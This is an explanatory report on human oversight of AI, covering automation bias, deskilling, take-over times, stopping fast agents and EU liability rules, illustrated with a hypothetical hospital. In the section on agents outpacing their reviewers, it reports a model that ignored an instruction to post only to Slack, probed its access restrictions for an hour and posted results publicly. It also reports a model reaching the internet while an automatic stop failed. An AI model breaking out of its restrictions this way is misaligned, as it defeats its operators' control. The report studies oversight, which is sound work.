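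The professionals followed the two kinds of AI equally often, but not very often. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In a conference abstract, Gaudeul and colleagues state the result more broadly, reporting that the professionals followed AI advice in 55% of cases. The advice did still change whom they favoured.

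| | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | Bias disappeared | Bias not reduced |
| Generic AI | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

The generic AI thus turned a bias against men into one against women, even though more than 400 people oversaw it and knew that it used gender. Gaudeul and colleagues interpret the results as *algorithm aversion*, a tendency to reject AI advice even when it would help, rather than automation bias. They found that people's stated preferences influenced their choices about as much with an AI as without one, and conclude that professionals overrode the fair AI partly to suit these preferences.

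Whether the overseers failed to notice the discrimination is less clear. The generic models predicted performance more accurately than the fair ones (about 92% against 85%), although the researchers did not check this on separate data. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following whichever AI they had. A recruiter who cared about the payment therefore had no reason to reject discriminatory advice and would have done better to follow it more often. In interviews with 13 participants, people put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that overseers do not act against discrimination than that they cannot see it.

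That makes it more worrying in one respect, because real recruiters also have employers and targets. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that organisations should monitor outcomes and give decision-makers data on their own performance and potential biases, instead of trusting each individual to correct the AI.

### Whether people and AI do better together

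Overseers can do harm by overriding good advice as well as by accepting bad advice. The hospital's AI is right about 9,500 scans and wrong about 500. If the radiologists corrected 60% of the errors, including the false flags, they would fix 300 scans. But if they also overrode the AI on just 3.2% of the scans it got right, they would introduce about 300 new errors, and the hospital would make about as many errors as the AI alone.

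Something like this seems to happen often. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64, where *g* is roughly the difference between two groups in standard deviations), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

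The loss depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI did, the combination performed worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). An experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, which Vaccaro and colleagues use as an illustration, found both effects with an AI that was 73% accurate on each task. People classifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, while people identifying fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, oversight works worst where the AI outperforms an organisation's staff, which is also where the organisation has most reason to use it.

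Later evidence, mostly from language models, is much the same. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison, and the human checks on the AI agents' work were small.

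Averages over such different tasks are not enough to predict what will happen in one radiology department. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) is more relevant because it examined seven medical studies. In three, doctors using the AI did better than either the doctors or the AI alone. In the other four, the AI did better than unaided doctors, but doctors using it did not correct enough of its errors to outperform the AI alone.

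### What helps people notice errors

Having people form a view before they see the AI's is the remedy with the clearest reasoning behind it. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) compared people who saw a computer's marks on a mammogram straight away with people who searched the image first. Those who searched first missed fewer cancers overall and raised no more false alarms. When people could choose whether to see the marks, few chose to see them.

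But people may still give up a correct first opinion. The physicians in the citation study all recorded their own answers first, yet they abandoned 15 of 23 correct ones when a source seemed to support the model. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) examines a stricter arrangement, in which a person and an AI judge separately and a second person decides if they disagree. If all three are right 80% of the time and err independently, the final decision is right about 90% of the time.

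The gain would be smaller when the AI misses a bleed, which is when the hospital needs it most, because the first radiologist has to see the bleed and the second has to agree. If each would independently find 80% of such bleeds, together they would confirm only 64%. The second radiologist might do better if the first could mark the spot, but her judgment would no longer be independent.

**Showing uncertainty.** In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomised 72 AI-trained physicians to see ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases either alone or with two aids. One aid stated the model's accuracy on benchmarks. The other showed a traffic light and a numerical rating for each case, which the researchers derived from three other language models. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.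 Physicians with the aids scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without them (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is encouraging, but the traffic light added the outputs of three more AI systems, so the physicians may have followed a better signal without checking any more carefully than before. Displaying the AI's own confidence is a weaker intervention, and Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that it made no significant difference on average.

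**Training and feedback.** The 44 physicians in Pakistan were still prone to automation bias after a general course on AI, though without an untrained group the study can't show whether the course helped. Warning people may also do little. The AI Act expects providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) raises the concern that providers will treat this as only a duty to notify.

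Practice on known errors has a better rationale, because people learn where the AI fails only if somebody tells them when it has. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review and found that only ten had any condition in which participants were told the correct answer after each case. People and AI together did somewhat better in those conditions, but no study had varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain the improvement.

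Feedback may also fail to stop people from missing rare targets. One idea is to add cases with known targets to the ordinary work, so that people see targets more often. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that this did no better than having two people screen each case, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls the effect of rarity "particularly stubborn". A hospital may still want to plant known errors to measure its catch rate, but planting them probably won't raise the rate much.

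### When explanations make matters worse

Explanations can make it harder for overseers to see where the AI went wrong, although many designers hope they will help. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study in which Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased AI advice reduced clinicians' accuracy, and that visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also describes a study in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors.

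The form of the explanation matters. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomised 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. When the model's leading diagnosis was wrong, this is how often the radiologists gave the same wrong answer:

- 25% to 31% of the time with a diagnosis and little or no explanation;
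- 63% to 80% with a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, each briefly justified;
- 30% with step-by-step reasoning.

The list of diagnoses misled doctors most, which is surprising because they learn to consider several diagnoses to avoid fixing on one too early. Perhaps the list made it look as if the AI had already weighed the alternatives. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning did best overall, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI. However, GPT-4 was wrong on only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format, and some of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning came from GPT-4 being right more often in that format. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the model did equally well in every format, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant effect.

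A reanalysis by Berger and colleagues may explain the mixed results. In the studies they covered, explanations without feedback were associated with clear losses compared with the better of human or AI alone (*g* = −0.31). Explanations with feedback were associated with gains (*g* = 0.30), though the range of uncertainty included zero. An explanation may help people once they have learned which explanations to believe, but until then it mostly gives them another reason to agree with the AI.

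### From the laboratory to the hospital

The experiments probably overstate how well people notice AI errors at work. The AI was wrong in 12 of the last 40 mammograms and in half the cases given to the physicians in Pakistan. Anyone who notices one such error has good reason to look for more, whereas the hospital's radiologists may go weeks without finding one. The mammography study of rare cancers also suggests that experiments overstate performance, because clinicians missed more cancers when they believed they were doing their real job than when they knew it was an experiment. They are unlikely to have cared less about what seemed to be real patients, so the rarity of cancers is the likelier explanation.

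Other differences may make people look worse at overseeing AI in studies than they are at work. Participants diagnosing a written case cannot examine the patient or ask a colleague. *AutoAnalysis* also found that crowdworkers, whom researchers often recruit for such studies, tended to benefit less from AI than other people.

Results from real head scans are more favourable to radiologists. In *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, a study at several centres, radiologists found all 45 brain bleeds that the AI missed, and the AI found all 12 that the radiologists missed. If the invented hospital had done as well, no bleeds would have gone undetected. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, by contrast, the first of two readers missed at least 24 of 176 bleeds on 3,902 head scans. The second reader found 16 of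 them, and at least one AI system found the other eight.

Such studies can easily leave out the failures that matter most, in which both the AI and the radiologist miss a bleed. In the comparison of three algorithms, experts re-examined only the 385 scans that at least one reader or AI system had flagged for a possible bleed. Nobody re-examined the other 3,517, so a scan with a bleed that everyone had missed would have been counted as clear. A perfect record of catching the AI's misses is therefore weak evidence unless someone has also checked the scans that both the AI and the radiologist cleared.

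The hospital therefore has to rely largely on its own test, which has to resemble normal work. If it hid a bleed in every tenth cleared scan, its radiologists would be more alert than usual, and their true catch rate in normal work could be lower than 60%. A test with 50 bleeds at the natural rate of one in 172 would need 8,600 scans, as many as the AI clears in a year. Better software would make testing harder. If the AI missed only 25 bleeds a year, they would be one in 343 of the scans it cleared, and the radiologists would have even less reason to expect one.

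## Whether overseers can intervene in time and stay skilled

A radiologist who spots a bleed that the AI missed still has to reach the patient in time. Suppose the software clears a scan at 10:00, and an emergency doctor sees the result and sends the patient home at 10:45. The radiologist opens the scan at 11:00, finds the bleed within three minutes and phones the ward at once. The hospital's test would count this as a catch, even though the patient has already left and now has to be found.

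### Five steps against a deadline

An intervention consists of five steps, and each takes time:

1. *Perceive*: the overseer notices a sign of trouble.
2. *Understand*: she works out what is wrong and what it could lead to.
3. *Decide*: she chooses what to do.
4. *Act*: she presses the button, turns the wheel or makes the call.
5. *Take effect*: the car slows down, or the ward stops the discharge.

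She succeeds if the five steps together take less time than she has between the first detectable sign of trouble and the point when it is too late to prevent the harm. Both times vary from case to case, so an assessor needs to know how often she would finish in time, which comparing averages won't show. If the hospital's radiologists catch 30 of the 50 missed bleeds but three of their warnings come too late, oversight protects 27 patients, or 54%.

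An organisation can help the overseer work faster or postpone the deadline. Training might save the radiologist a minute per scan. Requiring her signed report before doctors discharge a patient would gain much more time, although patients without a bleed would also wait longer. The deadline can't be postponed in this way for a car on a motorway.

### Take-over times

Researchers usually time how long a backup driver takes to start steering or braking after an automated car signals them to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter, Varotto and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies. The mean take-over time was 2.72 seconds, but the means for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers took longer when using a handheld device. They were quicker in urgent situations and when they had already been through a take-over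 in the same experiment, which is practice a real driver may go months without.

Individual drivers also vary a great deal. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a driving simulator at 70 miles per hour to resume control when there was no emergency.

| What the driver was doing | Fastest | Median | Slowest | Distance travelled at the median | Distance travelled by the slowest |
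|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the road | 1.97 s | 4.56 s | 25.75 s | 143 m | 806 m |
| Reading | 3.17 s | 6.06 s | 20.99 s | 190 m | 657 m |

A designer who allowed five seconds because the typical attentive driver needs 4.56 would leave many drivers unprepared, although the slowest could probably have hurried if they had been in danger. An engineer choosing a controllability class most needs to know how long the slowest drivers take.

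Drivers who have taken back the wheel may not drive well at first. Merat, Jamson, Lai and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after automated driving. A study that measures only the time until drivers first touch the wheel will miss most of this recovery.

United Nations Regulation No. 157, on automated lane-keeping, requires the car to begin bringing itself to a stop if the driver does not respond to a request to take over. The car normally waits at least ten seconds after the request before doing so. Some drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment needed longer than that, but under this rule the car remains under control even if the driver responds late.

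### Attention and awareness

All these drivers received a request, but an overseer who has to find the problem herself must keep paying attention, which people do badly when little happens. Mackworth (1948) studied this for Britain's Royal Air Force, whose radar operators were missing submarines. In the experiments in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, people watched a pointer move round a blank dial for two hours and reported the rare times it jumped two steps instead of one. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that.

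Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*. The rarity of targets is a separate problem, which can make people miss them from the start of a shift. A radiologist has one advantage over Mackworth's observers, because the scan stays on her screen until she finishes with it. The backup driver in a test vehicle is in much the same position as those observers. In the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, the backup driver was not watching the road.

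People can also look at the right things without understanding them. *Situation awareness* means perceiving a situation, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people make navigation decisions with different amounts of help from a computer, which then failed. Those who had relied on full automation took longer to decide on their own. They had perceived the facts about as well as the others but understood less of what they meant. Gaube and colleagues make situation awareness a condition for a safe handover, so a hospital that asks a radiologist to take over a blurred scan should give her the patient's history as well as the image.

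### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Bainbridge explained why better machines can make these problems worse. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts they do not know how to automate. The operator has to monitor a process that rarely goes wrong and take over when it does. But people cannot monitor well for long, and taking over requires skills the operator no longer practises.

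Bainbridge observed that operators in process plants came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator suddenly called in by an alarm has had no such preparation. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which need human intervention least often, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested how well people catch automation failures in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. People in a simple flight simulation steered and managed fuel while an automatic system watched for engine faults. When the system's reliability stayed constant, they detected 33% of the faults it missed. When its reliability kept changing, they detected 82%. People who only had to monitor did well in both conditions, so people seem to miss faults when they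 combine steady automation with other work, as a busy radiologist does when using software with a steady 95% accuracy.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens, Li and colleagues, 2014), a wider review, combined 18 experiments. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people performed worse when the automation failed. The loss was greatest once the automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions.

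This result may not hold for experts. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) studied licensed operators in a realistic nuclear control room simulator and did not find the expected trade-off. Unlike most people who oversee AI, those operators had long training and worked in crews, so the study gives more reason for optimism about what training can achieve than about oversight in an ordinary office.

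### Loss of skill

Some skills last longer than others. Casner, Geven, Recker and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with less and less automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and control of the aircraft were rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position, planning the next step and recognising instrument failures, which are skills that overseers depend on.

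The best-known evidence from medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk, Kitala and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the introduction, they used AI for some examinations and not others, depending on the date. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

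| | Examinations | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before the introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after the introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after the introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

An adenoma is a growth that can turn into cancer. The doctors' unaided detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), a relative drop of about a fifth. If the share of bleeds the hospital catches fell in the same proportion, from 60% to about 47%, it would miss about 26 a year instead of 20.

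The study does not prove that AI caused the fall. The patients before and after were different people, and the study included no comparable centres that went without AI over the same months. The doctors were also much busier, with 1,382 examinations in the later period against 795 in the earlier one, and hurried doctors may well find fewer adenomas. Even with AI's help, they found adenomas less often than they had without it in the earlier period, which suggests that something besides skill had changed. The study also cannot distinguish doctors who could no longer find adenomas from doctors who had stopped looking as hard. Three months is too short to tell whether the effect would last.

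It would still be unwise to ignore the result, because the doctors were experienced and still did nearly half their examinations unaided. People who start their careers with AI may be at greater risk, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that they may never acquire the skills they need to oversee it. Bainbridge had similarly argued that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of operators who had learned their trade by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

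Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI, but this can harm patients. If the hospital's radiologists read a tenth of all scans without the software, those scans would include about 100 bleeds. Radiologists who found 90% of them unaided would miss ten, compared with about two with the software. It would be safer for them to record their own reading before seeing the AI's result, since they would get the practice and patients would still benefit from the AI.

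### Agents that outpace their reviewers

Practice cannot make a person as fast as a computer. Bainbridge pointed out that if a computer decides faster than its operator can, the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

AI agents make this a common problem. According to Mitchell and colleagues, an agent's user has to follow its written reasoning, choice of tools, plans and exchanges with other programs, all of which arrive faster than anyone can properly review them. If an agent takes an action every five seconds and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one, she can check only 120 of the 720 actions it takes in an hour. Checking the other 600 would take her five more hours, during which the agent would take another 3,600.

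Reviewers cope by taking shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced software developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests. Shortcuts could also affect the AI's training, because if a developer trains an agent on its users' approvals, a tired user who approves any fluent explanation rewards the agent for fluency. Mitchell and colleagues raise this as a possibility and do not measure it.

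To use people's attention more sparingly, they propose that an organisation specify which actions an agent may take alone, have software check whatever needs no judgement, and group related actions so that a person reviews them together. If only 2% of the 720 actions needed approval, the reviewer would have about 14 an hour and could check them in seven minutes. Oversight would then depend on choosing the right 2%, because she would never see a harmful action that the filter let through.

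Organisations can also rotate reviewers, enforce breaks and track whether people approve faster as a session goes on. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such tracking is workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure without reviewing better. Their paper argues a position and collects remedies from other fields, so it does not establish how well the remedies work together on agents. To the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, they reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent acts, and its abilities may change before users adapt.

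Approving actions one at a time can fail even if the reviewer keeps up. OpenAI described a model that was instructed to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model also had the rules of a public coding contest, which required entrants to submit their results on the website GitHub, and it followed those instead. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in the restrictions that blocked outside access, found one, and posted the results publicly. A reviewer who saw a single command from that hour might have noticed nothing odd, while someone following the whole sequence would have had up to an hour to step in.

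### Stopping an agent in 35 seconds

Organisations that run fast agents therefore increasingly use software to monitor them and alert a person when something looks wrong. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes automated detectors that pass suspicious activity to more thorough automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. For the most serious alerts, it pages its safety, security and research teams and expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, which is a sensible default when they are still unsure.

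In November OpenAI added a faster way to carry out the decision. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system covers all the company's research jobs that run models, and it also stops their output if the system itself fails.

| Step | OpenAI's stated time | Actions by an agent that acts every five seconds |
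|---|---|---|
| Alert people to the activity | Up to 30 minutes | 360 |
| Understand it and decide | Up to 30 minutes | 360 |
| Stop the model's output | Up to 35 seconds | 7 |

If the August targets still apply, the 35 seconds are about 1% of the maximum time allowed for the whole response. Better detection and quicker decisions would save far more time than a faster switch. The switch still has to work. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that in a September incident, monitoring flagged the problem within 15 minutes, but the automatic stop failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours.

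### A stop is not always a safe state

Stopping a model's output prevents it from issuing new instructions, but does not recall an email the agent has already sent or necessarily end a program it has started on another computer. If a company halts an agent while it is moving patient records, half of the records could be left in the old database and half in the new one, and doctors might find neither database complete.

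Engineers use the term *safe state* for a condition in which a system can remain without unreasonable risk. A factory robot is usually in a safe state when it stands still. Whether a stopped car is in one depends on where it stopped and what is around it. In October 2023 in San Francisco, a driverless car run by Cruise hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. Pulling over is often safer because it gets a car out of traffic, but here the car should have stayed where it was. The following month, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how their software responded after a collision.

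Designers of a stop function must therefore decide what the system should do with unfinished work and who will take over the task. An agent could finish or reverse its current step before halting, if that step is not the harmful one. If an agent is breaking into another company's computers, an abrupt stop is probably better, even if it leaves a mess.

Switching off the hospital's AI does not lead to a safe state, even with enough radiologists on duty, if several years of using it have weakened their ability to read scans without it. The hospital could test for this by switching the software off for a planned day each year, with extra staff on duty, and having a second team check how many bleeds the radiologists find and how long patients wait for a result.

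## Who is liable when oversight fails

If the AI and the radiologist both miss a bleed and the patient suffers brain damage, the patient can seek compensation in two main ways. In a *negligence* claim, the patient argues that a person or an organisation was careless, and usually sues the radiologist or the hospital. In a *product liability* claim, the patient sues the provider, arguing that the software was defective, and can win without showing that anyone was careless.

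### Duty, breach and causation

A patient who claims negligence has to prove three things besides the injury. According to *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026), the framework is much the same in the United States and Germany:

- *Duty*: the defendant owed the patient reasonable care. A radiologist owes it to the people whose scans she reads, and the hospital owes it to its patients.
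- *Breach*: the defendant took less care than a reasonable person or organisation would have taken in the same position.
- *Causation*: the breach led to the injury.

American juries choose between experts hired by each side, while German courts routinely appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion often settles whether there was a breach.

A radiologist who misses a bleed hasn't necessarily breached her duty of care, because the bleed may have been so faint that most competent radiologists would have overlooked it. The hospital could still be at fault, for instance because it gave her too many scans to read in a shift. Even if the only mistake was hers, the hospital may have to pay, because employers are usually liable for their employees' carelessness.

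### The price of a second reading

The American judge Learned Hand suggested a way to decide how much care is enough in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while its attendant was ashore. Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B), in this case keeping someone on board, with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). Under the *Hand formula*, a defendant who omits a precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L. If the precaution would prevent only some accidents, P × L covers only the loss it would avoid.

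Suppose a second radiologist could reread all 8,600 scans that the hospital's AI clears, at 20 euros each, and would find half of the bleeds still undetected. An undetected bleed causes an average loss of 50,000 euros.

| | Catch rate 60% | Catch rate 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeds undetected after the first reading | 20 | 5 |
| Bleeds the second reading would find | 10 | 2.5 |
| Loss avoided per year | 500,000 euros | 125,000 euros |
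| Cost of the second reading per year | 172,000 euros | 172,000 euros |
| Does omitting it look negligent? | Yes | No |

The answer changes at a catch rate of about 86%, where the second reading would avoid as much loss as it costs. A liability analyst therefore needs the human-factors specialists' measurement of that rate to judge whether the hospital has been careless.

She also needs a good estimate of the loss. A young patient with severe brain damage may need care for decades, and if the average loss were above 68,800 euros, the hospital would look negligent even at 90%. It could also look negligent for skipping a cheaper precaution. If the hospital could identify the 2,000 cleared scans where a miss was most likely, rereading them would cost 40,000 euros. If those scans contained three of the five remaining bleeds, the second reader would find 1.5 of them on average and avoid a loss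 of 75,000 euros. The hospital could then defend its decision not to reread every scan, but it could not defend failing to reread those 2,000.

Courts do not apply the formula mechanically. Judges usually tell American jurors to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done, without giving them an equation. In most cases nobody knows B, P or L precisely, and many people would object to weighing a patient's brain damage against a hospital's budget. Courts have also traditionally judged doctors by what other doctors do, although Tacconelli and colleagues describe a shift towards asking what a competent physician would do with the knowledge and resources available. If other hospitals also read cleared scans only once, this hospital would have a respectable defence even at 60%.

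A defendant who followed the profession's usual practice might still be held liable. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington State held two eye doctors liable because they had not given a patient under 40 a simple test for glaucoma, even though their profession did not routinely test people of that age. The test was cheap and harmless, and the patient had lost much of her sight. Few courts have followed the decision.

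The hospital could also say that, before its test, it assumed a catch rate of 90%, and that at that rate the second reading was not worth the money. A patient injured before the test could reply that the hospital had no evidence for the figure, and that a reasonable hospital would have measured the rate before relying on it. A patient injured a year after the test has a much easier argument.

### Proving that a second reading would have helped

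Even if a court agrees that the hospital should have paid for second readings, each patient must prove that the lack of one caused their injury. In American and English courts, a claimant generally has to show that this is more likely than not. The second reader would find only half of the remaining bleeds, and a 50% chance is not enough. If that average were the only evidence, the hospital could have breached its duty to all 20 patients and owe them nothing.

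The result would reverse if the second reader were slightly better. If she could have found 60% of the remaining bleeds, each of the 20 patients could argue that she would probably have found theirs. The hospital might then owe them a million euros in total, although a second reading would have saved only 600,000.

Courts in France and in some American states avoid this jump by compensating patients for a *lost chance* of a better outcome. A patient who lost a 50% chance of avoiding a loss of 50,000 euros would receive 25,000. If all 20 patients claimed, the hospital would pay 500,000 euros, the same as the loss that the second reading would have avoided. This rule gives the hospital an incentive that matches the Hand formula, as long as injured patients find out what happened and sue.

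In practice a court would consider the average alongside an expert's opinion of how visible the bleed was on the patient's own scan. The opinion is better evidence than the average, but the expert knows there is a bleed to find, while the radiologist was looking at one cleared scan among many. A fairer test would be to have several radiologists read the scan among ordinary ones, without telling them why.

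### Software as a defective product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It explicitly counts software as a product, a point lawyers had disputed under the old rules. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes that, according to one of the directive's recitals, a developer of AI systems should count as a manufacturer. The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

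A product is *defective* if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the design, the instructions and any use that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee.

The hospital's software is probably not defective merely because it misses 5% of bleeds, especially if the provider disclosed that figure. A better version released next year would not by itself make this year's version defective either. The patient would have a stronger case if the software missed nearly every bleed on images from one make of scanner, or displayed a large green tick before the radiologist had looked at the scan. A provider can foresee that busy radiologists will rely on the tick. The patient's lawyer could also argue that bleed-detection software, like a smoke alarm, is a product "whose very purpose is to prevent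 damage". Courts must consider any failure by such a product.

The provider can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence in some circumstances. It can also normally avoid liability if the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the defect came from a software update within the provider's control or from its failure to supply an update that was necessary for safety.

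A hospital that alters its software can become liable as a manufacturer. If it retrained the AI on its own scans without the provider's involvement, and the change was substantial enough to create a new risk, it would legally count as the manufacturer of the modified product. It would have a defence if the defect was in a part the change had not affected.

### Access to evidence

Few patients could prove on their own that an AI system is defective, since the provider holds the test results and the design records. Under the directive, a patient who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the provider to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can take measures to protect trade secrets. It can also require the provider to present the evidence in an easily understood form, which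 could matter a good deal for evidence such as log files.

The patient still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. However, the court will presume that the product was defective if:

- the provider fails to disclose evidence that it had to disclose;
- the patient shows that the product breached mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent this kind of harm; or
- the patient shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal or reasonably foreseeable use.

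The AI Act's rules on designing systems for human oversight could count as mandatory safety requirements once they apply to the software. If a court finds the software defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, it will presume that the defect caused the damage.

The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the patient shows that it is likely but, even after disclosure, faces excessive difficulty proving it because the case is so technical. The provider can try to rebut any of these presumptions, for example by showing that its software had flagged the patient's bleed and that a fault in the hospital's network had lost the flag.

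These disclosure rules apply to the parties in the product liability case. The hospital, which holds the evidence that its radiologists catch only 60% of the AI's misses, is usually not a party. The patient would have to obtain that evidence under national rules of procedure or sue the hospital as well.

### Whether the radiologist's mistake reduces the provider's liability

Under Article 13 of the directive, a manufacturer remains liable for all of the damage if a defect and a third party's act or omission together caused it. The radiologist is a third party because she is neither the manufacturer nor the injured person. A provider therefore cannot reduce what it owes the patient by arguing, as providers often will, that the radiologist should have caught the error.

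Suppose a court finds defective software and a careless radiologist equally responsible for a loss of 50,000 euros. The patient can recover the full amount from the software provider, which can then try to recover 25,000 euros from the hospital if national law allows it. The provider, not the patient, therefore bears the risk that the hospital cannot pay.

The provider could not avoid this with a contract term that makes the radiologist responsible for every result, because the directive does not let manufacturers exclude or limit their liability to injured people by contract. Such a term may still affect how the provider and the hospital divide the cost.

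The rule helps the patient only if the software is defective. If it worked as well as people were entitled to expect and the radiologist was careless, the patient has a claim only against her or the hospital. The provider will therefore argue that the software was not defective, because it sold the software as an aid for trained readers who would check every scan. The patient can reply that a product that depends on human oversight has to be safe with the people who will actually oversee it, including tired ones.

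A court may reduce the compensation if the injured person was at fault. A driver who watches a film while the car steers, and is hurt when it fails to brake, may receive less or nothing because she was supposed to be overseeing the car. A pedestrian hit by the same car can recover in full from the manufacturer if the car was defective, however badly the driver behaved.

### Old and new rules side by side

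The directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The 1985 rules continue to apply to earlier products, so they will probably still cover the hospital's current software unless the provider substantially modifies it. For some years, two patients with identical injuries could have different rights because their hospitals bought software at different times.

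Member states must bring their laws into line with the directive by 9 December 2026, and patients will sue under those national laws. If a country misses the deadline, a patient there generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company. National courts would have to interpret existing law consistently with the directive as far as they can, but that may not be enough to create a new presumption or a right to disclosure.

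In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law for negligence claims, the AI Liability Directive, but in February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. These faults included a provider's failure to design a system that people could oversee effectively, and a user's failure to monitor the system as instructed. Without the directive, a patient who sues the hospital for poor oversight depends on national negligence law, while a patient who sues the provider benefits from the new presumptions in product liability law. Lawyers may therefore prefer to sue the provider, even when the hospital did more to cause the harm.

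### The moral crumple zone

Some researchers worry that overseers will be blamed regardless of what the law provides. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) describes how people may wrongly hold a human responsible for an accident when that person had limited control over the automated system. She calls this a *moral crumple zone* because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

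One of her main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The control room had no direct reading of the water level, and the indirect one was wrong. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that led to the accident. Yet a *Los Angeles Times* headline two weeks later read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

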